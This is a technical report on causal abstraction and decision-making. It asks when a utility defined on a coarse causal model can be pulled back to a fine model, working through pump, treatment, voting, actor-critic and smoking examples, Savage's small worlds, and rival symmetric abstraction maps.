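In both constructions, the fine reward is not a pullback of the coarse one. Pulling the coarse reward back in the label-swapping example gives the fine utility 1 − Y. This favours do(T = 0), which maps to the best coarse action.

### Indifference between realisations

If two fine interventions have the same image, their expected values under u∘τ both equal the expected utility of that image. An agent with the pulled-back utility is therefore indifferent between all fine interventions that realise the same coarse action. For example, running pump A alone and running pump B alone are both worth 2.

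The agent's indifference between the two actions is a stronger fact than u∘τ being constant on each fibre. Constancy makes the agent indifferent between outcomes in the same fibre, such as "A running, tank full" and "B running, tank full". For the agent to be indifferent between the actions, they must also produce those outcomes with the same probabilities, which exactness ensures. If pump B were weaker, the agent would still be indifferent between the two outcomes but would choose pump A.

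Lorenz and Tull's looser definition lets us count the wiring that runs B exactly when A is off as a realisation of do(F = 1). If we do, that wiring also has utility 2.

So an agent can give the instruction "run one pump" without knowing how anyone will carry it out. If a colleague picks pump A with probability 0.7 and pump B with probability 0.3, the expected utility is still 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) points out that people often know their actions only at the coarse level, because they can't observe the details of how they carry out those actions. In its example, someone sets a coarse variable that many different fine-grained wind maps could produce. It cites Spirtes and Scheines, who showed that such ambiguous manipulations can cause serious problems without further information. If the abstraction isn't exact, the value of the coarse action depends on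 how likely each realisation is, so the 2019 paper adds a probability distribution over realisations.

In the epidemic simulation that Dyer and colleagues use, a planner must choose one of ten communities to lock down, and wants as few infections as possible. A coarse model that takes less computation has four larger communities and longer time steps, so several lockdowns in the fine model map to the same coarse lockdown. The communities differ in how easily the virus spreads, so it matters which member of a group the planner picks. The algorithm tries each coarse lockdown equally often and discards any whose average result falls more than a set threshold below the best. It then uses the fine model to search among the remaining individual communities. With 20 trials in the coarse model and 100 in the fine one, and a small enough threshold, it lost less reward while learning than a standard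 algorithm that used only the fine model. If the abstraction were exact, the planner would be indifferent among the communities in the best group and could skip the search in the fine model.

### What the coarse model cannot express

The owner may care which pump runs. Suppose pump A is noisy and the noise lowers the owner's utility by 2, so that the fine utility is 10L − 3(A + B) − 2A. With the tank full, running A alone has utility 5 and running B alone has utility 7. Both states map to (F = 1, L = 1), so no utility on the coarse model can give them different values. In general, a fine utility is the pullback of some coarse utility exactly when it is constant on every fibre. A pullback is constant on every fibre because it depends only on the coarse state. Conversely, if a fine utility is constant on every fibre, we can define a coarse utility by giving each coarse state the common value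 of its fibre.

Averaging doesn't solve the problem. Without intervention, A is the running pump in half the cases where one pump runs and the tank is full, so the average for that state is 6. The correct number is 5 after do(A = 1, B = 0) and 7 after do(A = 0, B = 1), so any single number would be wrong for at least one of these actions.

Geiger and colleagues show that every constructive abstraction can be broken down into dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of one variable. Merging variables loses no preferences. If a single variable recorded the pair (A, B), we could still tell whether the noisy pump was running, although we could no longer set A without also setting B. We lose the preference about the noisy pump when we merge the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "one pump". Dropping a variable loses every preference about it. In the cancer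 drug example, the coarse model has no variable for wealth, so a utility defined on it can't give more weight to a poor patient's recovery.

The intervention map can also lose preferences. Suppose pump A has a stiff switch, and the extra effort of turning it lowers the operator's utility by 1. This penalty depends on the action, not the resulting state, so u∘τ doesn't include it. If we subtract it separately, running A alone is worth 1 and running B alone is worth 2, although both actions map to do(F = 1). We can carry action penalties over to the coarse model only if all realisations of a coarse action have the same penalty.

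### Interventions outside the list

The pulled-back utility has an expected value under every fine intervention, including the 12 that have no image in the pump example. With B left to its coin toss, the expected utility is 2.5 if pump A is switched on and 1.5 if it is switched off. If the tank is also fixed, the expected utility is 5.5 or −4.5 with A on and 8.5 or −1.5 with A off, depending on the tank's state. Exchanging A and B gives the same six values. None of them equals the expected utility of any intervention in the coarse model.

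An operator who can reach only A's switch has three options: do nothing (worth 2), switch A off (1.5) or switch A on (2.5). Only doing nothing has an image in the coarse model. An operator relying on that model would therefore have no reason to touch the switch, and would be 0.5 worse off on average than if they switched A on.

Extending ω by guesswork doesn't help. Switching on pump A is worth 2.5, but the coarse model would predict 2 if we treated it as do(F = 1) and 3 if we treated it as do(F = 2). The first guess would also give do(F = 1) three supposed realisations, worth 2, 2 and 2.5, so the indifference result would no longer hold.

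We can still get the right answer if we know something about pump B. Since B's toss is fair and nothing else affects it, leaving B alone has the same effect as tossing a coin between do(A = 1, B = 0) and do(A = 1, B = 1), which gives the average of 2 and 3, or 2.5. But this relies on a fact about B that the coarse model contains only if it keeps the two tosses as separate noise variables. That version also gives 2.5 once we allow soft interventions. The proof above never assumed that interventions are hard, so it also applies to the longer list of interventions.

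Beckers and Halpern give an example in which the list of admissible interventions has to be short. Ninety-nine people vote on a proposition, and the campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of the same group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The coarse model keeps only each group's vote total and the overall result, and the admissible interventions set only the advertisements. Suppose the campaign's utility is 1 if the proposition passes and 0 otherwise, and someone finds a way to make the third voter vote yes. Beckers and Halpern say it is unclear what the coarse image of this intervention would be, but the expected value of the pulled-back utility can still be calculated. If the other 98 voters each vote yes with probability one half, independently, it rises from 0.5 to about 0.54.

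### When the models contain agents

The fine model may itself contain agents with goals. Jørgensen and colleagues represent these goals as functions rather than variables. They describe the relation between a utility and the variables as constitutive rather than causal, citing Xia and Bareinboim for the distinction. For an agent who wants bicycles, being well off consists in there being many bicycles, whereas a running pump causes a tank to fill.

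Utilities also pull back more cleanly as functions than as variables. Suppose a fine model lists every bicycle in every shed, and τ counts them. One agent's utility is the count and the other's is minus the count. After the pullback, the two utilities are still opposites in every fine state. If they were variables, someone could intervene on one and leave the other unchanged, and both agents could be satisfied at once.

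A utility variable would also make the abstraction harder to test. Suppose the coarse pump model had a variable U with the equation U = 10L − 3F. The model would then contain the intervention do(U = 10), which sets the utility to 10 even if both pumps are running and the tank is empty. A strong abstraction would need a realisation of this intervention, meaning a way for an operator to raise the utility without changing the real pumps or tank.

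Jørgensen and colleagues' actor and critic form a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The actor chooses action 0 or 1, which affects which of two states the environment enters, and the state affects the chance of a reward. The critic publishes a rating for each action. The actor's utility is the rating of the action it chooses, and the critic's utility is minus the squared difference between that rating and the actual reward.

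Let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities that actions 0 and 1 lead to state 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. The critic does best by rating each action at its expected reward, which is r₀(1 − s₀) + r₁s₀ for action 0 and r₀(1 − s₁) + r₁s₁ for action 1. The actor picks the action with the higher rating. With the invented numbers s₀ = 0.2, s₁ = 0.7, r₀ = 0.1 and r₁ = 0.9, the ratings are 0.26 and 0.66, so the actor picks action 1. Swapping r₀ and r₁ changes the ratings to 0.74 and 0.34, so the actor picks action 0.

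The coarse model drops the critic, the rating and both utilities. It keeps the action, the state and the reward, and has a single agent whose utility is the reward. This agent picks whichever action has the higher expected reward, and its choice matches the actor's for all values of the four probabilities. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarse model is a valid strong abstraction, in a version of the theory whose interventions can change the probabilities as well as fix the variables. An earlier paper by Kenton and colleagues had suggested the single-agent model as an alternative description but did not argue for its validity.

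Since τ leaves the reward unchanged, the pulled-back utility is the reward. With the first set of numbers, its expected value is 0.66 in both models. It describes what the actor and critic achieve together, but it isn't the utility of either one. This matters for predicting behaviour because a standard graphical test for single agents suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the state, while the coarse model shows that the system as a whole does.

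The coarse model has no variable for the rating, so the actor's own utility can't be stated on it. In the fine model, Jørgensen and colleagues represent the two utilities as variables. This departs from their own definition, but it follows Kenton and colleagues' presentation. They note that the utilities could instead have been computed from the other variables.

The list of admissible interventions covers changes to the action, the state and the reward, but not to the critic alone. Suppose someone fixes the critic's ratings at 1 for action 0 and 0 for action 1. The actor then picks action 0, and the expected reward falls to 0.26. The pulled-back utility gives the correct value for this outcome. But the coarse model has no critic, so it still predicts action 1 and an expected reward of 0.66.

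Even when every agent has the same utility, an abstraction with a single agent may fail. In another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. The natural coarse model has one agent that chooses for both, and it always chooses 1 for each. But if each agent only makes its best response to the other's choice, both choosing 0 is also stable, because neither gains by switching alone. Without intervention, the utility is therefore 2 in the coarse model but may be only 1 in the fine one. The abstraction becomes valid if each agent chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice.

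## Comparing it with a utility already held at the fine level

The owner of a system may have preferences about its fine states before anyone builds a coarse model. If the owner of the pumps knows what each pump costs to run, she already has a utility v over the eight fine states and doesn't need to pull one back. She may still want to decide with the simpler model, so she needs to know whether some coarse utility w can replace v. It can if, for every admissible intervention i,

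E[v | do(i)] = E[w | do(ω(i))].

The two models then rank the admissible actions in the same order, for the same reason as with a pulled-back utility. Either of two conditions on v and the fine model is enough to guarantee that such a w exists. This report works out the derivations, which assume an exact abstraction.

### Constant values and fixed mixtures

In the simplest case, v is constant on every fibre. As shown above, v is then the pullback of a coarse utility w, and the equation holds. Here the owner doesn't care about anything the map leaves out, so the probabilities of the states within a fibre don't matter.

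An owner who does care about those details can still use the coarse model if the mixture of fine states within each fibre never changes. Write c(s | t) for the probability that the system is in fine state s, given that it is somewhere in the fibre of t. Suppose c(s | t) is the same under every admissible intervention that gives the fibre any probability. Let w(t) be the average of v over the fibre, weighted by c(s | t). Then

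E[v | do(i)] = Σₛ P(s | do(i)) × v(s)

= Σₜ (probability of the fibre of t under do(i)) × Σₛ c(s | t) × v(s)

= Σₜ Q(t | do(ω(i))) × w(t)

= E[w | do(ω(i))].

In the second line, the inner sum runs over the states in the fibre of t. The third line uses exactness and the definition of w.

The proof requires only that the average of v within each fibre stay the same. It does if v is constant within each fibre or if the mixture is fixed, and either condition is enough on its own. An owner who wants the method to work for every possible v needs the fixed mixture, because if v is 1 in a single fine state s and 0 elsewhere, its average over the fibre containing s is c(s | t), which must therefore stay the same.

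If the admissible interventions include setting every fine variable at once, as they do for the pumps, an average over a fixed mixture can't replace a utility v that varies within a fibre. Setting the system to state s gives v(s) for certain in the fine model, and the image of that action gives w(τ(s)) for certain in the coarse model. The two can be equal for every s only if v is constant on fibres.

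### The pumps with unequal costs

Let v = 10L − 5A − B, so running pump A lowers utility by 5 and running pump B lowers it by 1. When nobody intervenes and exactly one pump is running, it is equally likely to be A or B, so the average reduction is 3. The reduction is 6 when both pumps run and 0 when neither does. The averaged utility is therefore w = 10L − 3F, the coarse utility used so far.

| Fine intervention | Expected v, fine model | Expected w, coarse model |
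|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| do(A = 0, B = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| do(A = 1, B = 0) | 0 | 2 |
| do(A = 0, B = 1) | 4 | 2 |
| do(A = 1, B = 1) | 3 | 3 |

An operator who uses the coarse model runs both pumps and gets 3, but running B alone would give 4. The abstraction is still exact, so testing the map wouldn't reveal the problem. Experience wouldn't reveal it either, because the operator gets the expected average of 3, and the table is wrong only for actions the operator doesn't take.

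No other coarse utility would match v either. From worst to best, v ranks the four pump settings as A alone, neither, both, and B alone. Since A alone and B alone both map to do(F = 1), a coarse utility would have to rank do(F = 1) below do(F = 0) and above do(F = 2), while ranking do(F = 2) above do(F = 0).

The same w is correct for an operator who can't choose the pump. Suppose the only way to run one pump is the earlier wiring, which runs B exactly when A is off, and Lorenz and Tull's looser definition counts it as a realisation of do(F = 1). A's coin toss then determines which pump runs, so each runs half the time, just as when nobody intervenes. The mixture is fixed if the list contains only this wiring, doing nothing, switching both pumps on or off, and any of these combined with setting the tank. The wiring is worth 2 in both models, and running both pumps really is the best way to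 set them.

Even then, w depends on the toss probabilities as well as the owner's preferences. If A's toss came up 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the running pump would be A in 60% of the cases where exactly one pump runs. The average cost of one pump would rise to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, although the owner's preferences haven't changed. She would have to revise w whenever she learned more about the tosses, which is never necessary with a pulled-back utility.

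### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage discussed this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, long before anyone wrote about causal abstraction. In his theory, a person chooses among acts, which are functions that assign a consequence to each possible state of the world. Preferences that satisfy seven postulates reveal both a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence. Taken literally, the theory covers only one decision, how to live one's whole life. Savage (1972) calls the setting of that decision the grand world, and asks when a person can safely analyse a smaller decision by itself.

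Savage's example is Jones, who can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. The outcomes of this small decision are uncertain prospects in the grand world, although the simplest analysis treats them as three certain pleasures. The convertible is fragile and worth having only if Jones gets the long holiday in a warm place he hopes for. He would regret buying either car if a relative fell ill and he needed the money, and would be glad he had bought one if prices rose sharply. Savage therefore defines each small-world state as a set of grand-world states, which corresponds to a fibre, and each small-world consequence as a grand-world act. The utility of a small-world consequence is its expected value in the grand world, which is an average like w.

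Savage distinguishes two kinds of success. A small world that satisfies the seven postulates by itself is a pseudo-microcosm. It is a true microcosm only if the probabilities and utilities that it reveals also agree with those of the grand world. He found, to his surprise, that the average values always work as utilities in a pseudo-microcosm. The probabilities are what can go wrong. If h is a better prize than g, the probability that the person's choices seem to assign to an event B is

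Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where P and E are the grand-world probability and expected value. The formula inflates the probability of events in which the better prize is worth more than usual.

Suppose that next summer is equally likely to be fine or wet, and that the convertible is worth 9 to Jones in a fine summer and 1 in a wet one, while no prize is worth 0. The car's average value is 5. A lottery ticket that pays out the car only in a fine summer is worth 4.5 to him, and one that pays out only in a wet summer is worth 0.5. The small-world calculation with the true probabilities gives 2.5 for both. Someone who watched Jones choose tickets and assumed the car was always worth 5 to him would conclude that he thought a fine summer 90% likely.

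In Savage's own, more abstract example, the grand-world states are the points of a square, all equally likely, and the small-world states are its vertical lines. The prizes are nothing and various multiples of one fixed prize whose value varies from point to point. The small world is always a pseudo-microcosm, but it is a microcosm only if the average value of the prize is the same along every vertical line.

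Adding a sedan worth 6 in any weather would expose the problem in Jones's case. He would prefer the convertible in a fine summer and the sedan in a wet one, which violates one of Savage's postulates, that the ranking of consequences does not depend on the event. If the only consequences are getting the convertible and getting nothing, their ranking never changes, so checking this postulate does not reveal the problem.

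The condition for a pseudo-microcosm to be a microcosm is that, for every pair of small-world consequences f and f′ and every event B with positive probability,

E(f − f′ | B) = E(f − f′).

In other words, learning which small-world event has occurred must not change the average difference in value between any two prizes. This is slightly weaker than requiring the average of v within a fibre to stay the same, because it allows an event to make every prize more valuable by the same amount. In Savage's theory, that added value doesn't affect the choice between acts, because acts don't influence which state occurs and so all gain equally. But in a causal model, an action can change the probability of the event. For example, running a pump makes a full tank more likely, so the extra value of a full tank affects the choice.

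Savage admitted that nobody can check his condition "without taking the grand world much too seriously". He was confident that it holds in some cases, such as a lottery with numbered tickets drawn from a drum, because the numbers affect a person's life only through the prizes. He also thought a false microcosm was unlikely to mislead people, although he saw the lack of a practical test as a reason for caution. His confidence is better justified for lotteries than for the pumps, where an ordinary choice between two switches changes the average cost of "one pump" from 5 to 1.

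He also noted that a prize often lets its winner choose among several acts, as when someone wins cash and decides how to spend it. As a first approximation, he suggested valuing such a prize by the best act it makes available. For the pumps, this rule gives one running pump a cost of 1 instead of 3, so do(F = 1) becomes worth 4, which is correct for an operator who then chooses pump B. But the rule overvalues doing nothing at 3 instead of 2, because the coin tosses run the expensive pump as often as the cheap one.

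Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, treats the problem as a reason to change the formula for expected utility. Savage's formula is guaranteed to be correct only for grand-world decisions, where the state and the act together settle everything the agent cares about. Joyce prefers Richard Jeffrey's formula, which gives the same answer however finely one divides up the possibilities. It multiplies the probability of each possibility given the act by the value of that possibility and the act together, then adds up the results.

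We can divide the possibilities for the pumps into "tank full" and "tank empty", and take the probabilities under each intervention. Running A alone has a value of 5 with a full tank and −5 with an empty one, so its expected value is 0. Running B alone has values of 9 and −1, which gives 4. With no intervention, A and B are each running in 70% of the cases where the tank is full and 30% of those where it is empty, so the values are 5.8 and −1.8, which gives 2. All three answers match the fine model. But the value of "tank full" is different for each action, and we need the fine model and v to calculate it. Jeffrey's formula therefore avoids the error but doesn't give us a utility over coarse states.

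Causal decision theorists object to Jeffrey's use of ordinary conditional probabilities, because an act can be evidence of a good outcome without causing it. Joyce accepts this objection for choosing acts, but he keeps Jeffrey's formula as an account of how desirable a prospect is and argues that causal decision theory needs it too.

Binmore (2017) reports in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage called it "preposterous" to use his theory outside a small world, although many of his followers use it everywhere. Together with Joyce's point, this means that the theory's formula is guaranteed to work in the grand world, which is too complicated for anyone to analyse, but may fail in the small worlds where people can use it. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, argues that this is no reason to abandon probabilistic decision theory, because its rivals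 also work with simplified descriptions. He is replying to proponents of conviction narrative theory, a psychological account of how people decide under uncertainty, who fault probabilistic theories for failing on grand-world problems but test their own on small-world ones.

### When the best fine action maps to a worse coarse one

When the two models have separate rewards, Proposition 5.1 of Zennaro and colleagues, mentioned above, rules out a shortcut in which a learner finds the best action in the fine model, maps it up with ω and keeps using its image in the coarse model.

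In their own example with rescaled rewards, the treatment T is 0 or 1, and the outcome Y has three values, which are also the rewards. The coarse model keeps the treatment and merges the two lower outcomes.

| Outcome in the fine model | Fine reward | Coarse reward | Probability under do(T = 0) | Probability under do(T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Middle | 1.1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
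| High | 1.2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The coarse model gives its lower outcome a probability of 0.6 under T = 0 and 0.55 under T = 1. These are the sums of the first two rows, so the square commutes. The expected reward is 1.115 for T = 0 and 1.1 for T = 1 in the fine model, but 0.4 for T = 0 and 0.45 for T = 1 in the coarse model. The best fine action therefore maps to the worse coarse action.

Pulling a utility back to the fine model still preserves its ranking of the treatments here. The pullback of the coarse reward gives 0 to the low and middle outcomes and 1 to the high one, so its expected values in the fine model are 0.4 and 0.45, as in the coarse model. The fine reward isn't that pullback, because it gives the low and middle outcomes different values. Treatment also changes the proportions of low and middle outcomes within their fibre, and the average fine reward in that fibre is about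 1.058 under T = 0 and 1.018 under T = 1. Neither of the two conditions therefore holds.

With only two actions, a coarse reward can still match both expected values. Solving two equations in two unknowns gives 1.235 for the lower coarse outcome and 0.935 for the higher one, which reproduce 1.115 and 1.1 exactly. But the higher outcome then has the lower reward, even though every fine outcome in the lower fibre is worse than the high outcome. Anyone who used this reward to decide which outcome to set directly would pick the wrong one. Matching expected values on a short list of actions therefore doesn't show that a coarse utility represents what the owner wants.

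The reward discrepancy measures this kind of mismatch and is zero for a pulled-back utility. Zennaro and colleagues compute it with the Wasserstein 2-distance, which is the square root of the smallest average squared distance moved, over all ways of moving probability from the fine rewards to the relabelled ones. They calculate this distance for each action and take the largest as the reward discrepancy.

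In the example, the way to relabel the rewards under T = 0 with the smallest average squared distance moves 1 to 0, 1.1 to 0 and 1.2 to 1. That average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.35 × 1.21 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.6895, so the distance is about 0.83. Under T = 1 the distance is about 0.77, so the reward discrepancy is the larger of the two, 0.83. The two actions differ in expected fine reward by only 0.015, and a discrepancy so much larger than that gap could easily reverse their ranking. One of the paper's error bounds guarantees that a small enough discrepancy can't.

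A large reward discrepancy doesn't prove that the ranking has changed, because the measure depends on the scale of the rewards. If the fine reward were always the coarse reward plus 1, the discrepancy would be 1, but the best action would be the same. In the example, subtracting 1 from the fine rewards and multiplying by 5 turns them into 0, 0.5 and 1 without changing any decision. The discrepancy falls to about 0.30, while the gap between the actions grows to 0.075. Choosing the closest matching scale first is better, because the remaining discrepancy then reflects what the map has merged. For the pumps, the discrepancy between v and its average w is 2, because each pump's cost is 2 away from the average of 3. The best and second-best pump settings differ by only 1.

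In their simulations, transferring information from the fine model sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. In the label-swapping case, a learner that copied the best action from the fine model lost reward indefinitely, while a standard algorithm that learned from scratch in the coarse model found the best action. A learner that began with expected rewards transferred from the fine model did better than learning from scratch when the fine outcomes were worth 0, 1 and 2, but worse when they were worth 0.4, 0.5 and 10. Transfer also helped in a more realistic advertising problem based on data from Adobe, where the coarse model ignored when advertisements went out and simplified the campaign's products and purposes.

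### Coarsening by utility

Another approach starts with the utility and builds the coarse variables around it. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, propose this as a change to causal feature learning, a method that Chalupka and colleagues developed for finding coarse variables in detailed data. The original method doesn't take utility into account. It merges two values of a cause if each effect has the same probability under both, and two values of an effect if they are equally probable under every value of the cause.

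Kinney and Watson object to this with an invented example about smoking. A person smokes Marlboro, smokes another brand, or does not smoke, and dies before 50, between 50 and 69, between 70 and 89, or at 90 or over.

| Choice | Before 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or over | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 (−950) | 0.25 (1100) | 0.698 (2100) | 0.026 (2150) | 1772 |
| Another brand | 0.024 (−990) | 0.25 (1050) | 0.702 (2050) | 0.024 (2145) | 1729 |
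| Not smoking | 0.001 (−1000) | 0.05 (1000) | 0.948 (2000) | 0.001 (2050) | 1947 |

Each cell gives a probability, followed by the person's utility in brackets. The original method keeps the two kinds of smoker apart because their probabilities differ very slightly. It also merges dying before 50 with dying at 90 or over, because the two are equally likely under each choice. A person who cares how long they live can't use that merged outcome, because a non-smoker's utility is −1000 for dying before 50 and 2050 for dying at 90 or over.

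Kinney and Watson replace both rules. In their pragmatic causal feature learning, two outcomes merge only if they have the same utility under every value of the cause. This is the requirement that v be constant on fibres, applied separately for each action. In the smoking example, no outcomes merge. Two values of the cause merge if both have the highest expected utility available, or if neither does, so the new cause variable has only two values, "best" and "not best". In the smoking example, these are "non-smoker" and "smoker", a division Kinney and Watson think most people would find sensible.

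The division into best and not best works only while the best option is available. Suppose the person has ruled out giving up smoking. Marlboro is now the best choice, by a margin of about 43, but both brands have the same coarse value, "smoker", so the person can't use the coarse variable to choose between them. Applying the rule again to the two remaining options would separate them. The merged outcomes can stay merged when an option is removed, because they have equal utility under every value of the cause.

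The result is worse for the pumps with v = 10L − 5A − B. Running B alone is the best of the four settings, so the rule merges the other three: running neither pump, A alone or both, which are worth 1, 0 and 3. If a new regulation prohibited running B without A, an operator who knew only that the remaining settings were "not best" could pick A alone and get 3 less than by running both. The merged setting also has no single effect on the tank, which fills with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 depending on which pumps run, so no coarse model that treats it as one intervention can be an exact abstraction.

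A second definition in the same paper avoids the missing-option problem. For observational data, Kinney and Watson merge two values of the cause if they have the same expected utility, whether or not it is the highest. In their simulated dataset, the cause values −2, −1, 1 and 2 have expected utilities of 2.25, 4.5, 7.5 and 2.25, so only −2 and 2 merge. If the best value, 1, became unavailable, an agent could still see that −1 was the next best. The rule based on the highest expected utility would group −1 with −2 and 2.

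Expected utilities can still be equal only because of the particular probabilities. In the same dataset, the effect also has the values −2, −1, 1 and 2. When the cause is −2, an effect of −2 has utility 1 and an effect of 2 has utility 4. When the cause is 2, these utilities are swapped. The two expected utilities agree only because both effects have a probability of 0.248. If an effect of −2 had probability 0.1 and an effect of 2 had probability 0.396, with the rest unchanged, the expected utility would be about 2.69 when the cause is −2 and 1.80 when it is 2. The average utility within a fibre of the merged model depends on which value of the cause produced it, so the errors cancel only for the original probabilities.

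Kinney and Watson also consider the objection that their method discovers nothing about the world and only repeats an arbitrary agent's interests. They reply that scientific discovery always depends on goals, including the discovery of which coarse states matter. Their analysis of 13,140 weeks of wind speeds and sea temperatures in the equatorial Pacific illustrates both the objection and the reply. The original method had found four wind patterns in these data, including one that causes El Niño. Kinney and Watson gave their algorithm a utility that strongly favoured sea temperatures near 26°C. It found only one distinct wind pattern, a strong version of the westerly winds that cause El Niño, and made no important distinction among the others. An agent that preferred a different temperature might need different coarse variables, and would have to go back to the wind data to find them.

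## Finding rival maps, comparing their verdicts and deciding between them

Every calculation for the pumps so far has used the map that counts the running pumps and records whether the tank is full. Another map passes all the same tests. It counts the pumps that are off, and records whether the tank is not full:

τ*(a, b, l) = (2 − a − b, 1 − l)

When both pumps are off in the fine model, the tank fails to fill with probability 0.9. The inverted map τ* turns "both pumps off" into F = 2 and "tank not full" into L = 1, and the coarse model also gives L = 1 a probability of 0.9 when F = 2. The probabilities match for every other pump setting too, and when nobody intervenes. The models even match context by context if we reverse both coin tosses and replace E₃ with 1 − E₃ in the coarse context. The inverted map computes F from the pumps alone and L from the tank alone, so it satisfies even the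 strictest of Beckers and Halpern's definitions.

The utility u = 10L − 3F now pulls back to

(u∘τ*)(a, b, l) = 10(1 − l) − 3(2 − a − b) = 4 − [10l − 3(a + b)],

which is 4 minus the utility that the original map gives. Every preference between actions is therefore reversed.

| Pumps running | Expected utility, original map | Expected utility, inverted map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| One | 2 | 2 |
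| Both | 3 | 1 |

An agent using the inverted map would switch both pumps off and expect a utility of 3, the same utility that an agent using the original map expects from running both.

### Two sources of rival maps

The inverted map exists because the coarse pump model has a symmetry. Exchanging 0 and 2 in F, and 0 and 1 in L, leaves all its interventional distributions unchanged. If a coarse model has a symmetry σ and τ is an exact map to it, then σ∘τ is also exact, because τ produces the right distribution and σ preserves it. This argument applies to every intervention on the list, so a longer list wouldn't rule out the inverted map.

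Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove a result in the other direction for models without randomness. If two constructive abstractions have the same fibres, they differ only in the names they give to the coarse values. So if both lead to the same coarse model, the renaming must be a symmetry of that model.

Renaming doesn't change the pulled-back utility if u changes along with the map. If we replace τ with σ∘τ and u with u∘σ⁻¹, the pulled-back utility is u∘σ⁻¹∘σ∘τ = u∘τ. Zaghw and colleagues assume this kind of updating when they show that an abstraction remains valid under a change of representation. But the owner of the pumps wrote u in terms of F and L before the fine model existed, and nothing in either model ties the word "full" to a particular fine state.

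Rival maps can also have different fibres if the fine model contains two subsystems with the same causal structure. Suppose the site has a second pair of pumps, C and D, and a second tank, M, which obey the same equations as A, B and L. One exact map to the coarse model depends only on A, B and L, and another depends only on C, D and M. A utility that is higher when "the tank" is full then pulls back to a preference about tank L under the first map and tank M under the second.

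Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) give a very small example from neural networks in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The calculation x − x + x copies its input, and setting either the first or the last term to 5 makes the output 5, because the other two terms cancel. A coarse model with a single variable for "the copy" can therefore locate it in either term. Setting both terms to 5 gives 10 − x, which fits neither map, so both maps pass only if the list of interventions leaves out that joint one.

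### When the verdicts agree

Two rival maps can lead to the same choices. Let v₁ and v₂ be the utilities pulled back along them. If v₂ = a × v₁ + b for some positive a, every action has the same rank under both. The converse holds if the agent can bring about any fine state for certain and can randomize between actions. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two utilities that rank all gambles over fine states alike must be positive affine transformations of each other.

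For a symmetry σ of a finite model, the condition u∘σ = a × u + b, with a positive, simplifies to u∘σ = u. Applying σ repeatedly eventually returns every state to itself, so the utility must also return to u. If u is not constant, this requires a = 1 and b = 0. An owner who wanted exactly one pump running and didn't care about the tank would meet the simpler condition. In an infinite model, b need not be zero. If u is an agent's position along an endless line, moving every label one step adds 1 to every utility and changes no decision.

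When the condition fails, the maps may still agree on the best action. Suppose the owner pays nothing for running the pumps but earns a bonus of 6 when exactly one is on. The expected utilities for running none, one and both are 1, 11 and 9 under the original map, and 9, 11 and 1 under the inverted map. Running one pump is best under both maps, although they rank the other two options in opposite order.

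Some symmetries of the fine model don't produce a rival map. For example, exchanging pumps A and B leaves the fine model unchanged, but it also leaves τ unchanged, because τ adds the two pumps together.

### The label swap and the tolerance

The effect of a tolerance for error is easiest to see with two variables. X and Y are each 0 or 1, and X causes Y. The probability that Y = 1 is 0.8 under do(X = 1) and 0.2 under do(X = 0). If nobody intervenes, X is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The fine and coarse models have the same equations, and the utility function is u = Y.

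The identity map and the map that swaps 0 and 1 in both variables are both exact. Under do(X = 1), the fine model gives Y = 0 a probability of 0.2. The swap turns this into a probability of 0.2 for Y = 1 under do(X = 0), which matches the coarse model. With the identity map, setting X to 1 has an expected utility of 0.8 and setting it to 0 has an expected utility of 0.2. With the swap, the pulled-back utility is 1 − Y, so these two values trade places and the preferred action changes from X = 1 to X = 0.

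This is the label swap from Example 5.2 of Zennaro and colleagues. It is exact because X = 1 produces Y = 1 as often as X = 0 produces Y = 0. They say this limiting case may be unlikely in practice because real causal relationships are usually asymmetric.

A small asymmetry makes the swap inexact. Suppose P(Y = 1) under do(X = 0) is 0.3 instead of 0.2. The swap then predicts that Y = 1 with probability 0.2 where the coarse model has 0.3, and 0.7 where it has 0.8. If we define the consistency error as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, the error is 0.1. A user who insists on exactness would reject the swap, but one who allows errors of up to 0.1 would accept it. Choosing by the swap, that user would set X to 0, which makes Y = 1 with probability 0.3 when 0.8 was available.

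In general, let p₁ and p₀ be the probabilities that Y = 1 under do(X = 1) and do(X = 0). The error of the swap is |p₁ + p₀ − 1|, and choosing by the wrong map loses |p₁ − p₀|. These two quantities are unrelated. When p₁ = 0.99 and p₀ = 0.01, the swap has no error, but the wrong choice loses 0.98. Near-symmetry isn't especially rare. If p₁ and p₀ were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the swap would pass a tolerance of 0.1 in 19% of cases.

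Zennaro and colleagues prove that abstraction preserves the best action if the consistency error plus the reward discrepancy is at most half the gap between the best and second-best actions. That limit is 0.3 in the symmetric example. If the fine reward is Y, the swap has a reward discrepancy of √0.6, or about 0.77, so it fails this check. But the check requires an existing fine-level reward. If only the coarse utility u is given, each map defines its own fine reward by pulling u back, so the reward discrepancy is zero for both maps and both pass.

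### Rival maps in neural networks

Researchers who use a short algorithm as the coarse model of a neural network face many more rival maps. To test a map, they run the network on one input, overwrite part of its internal activity with values from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The proportion of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

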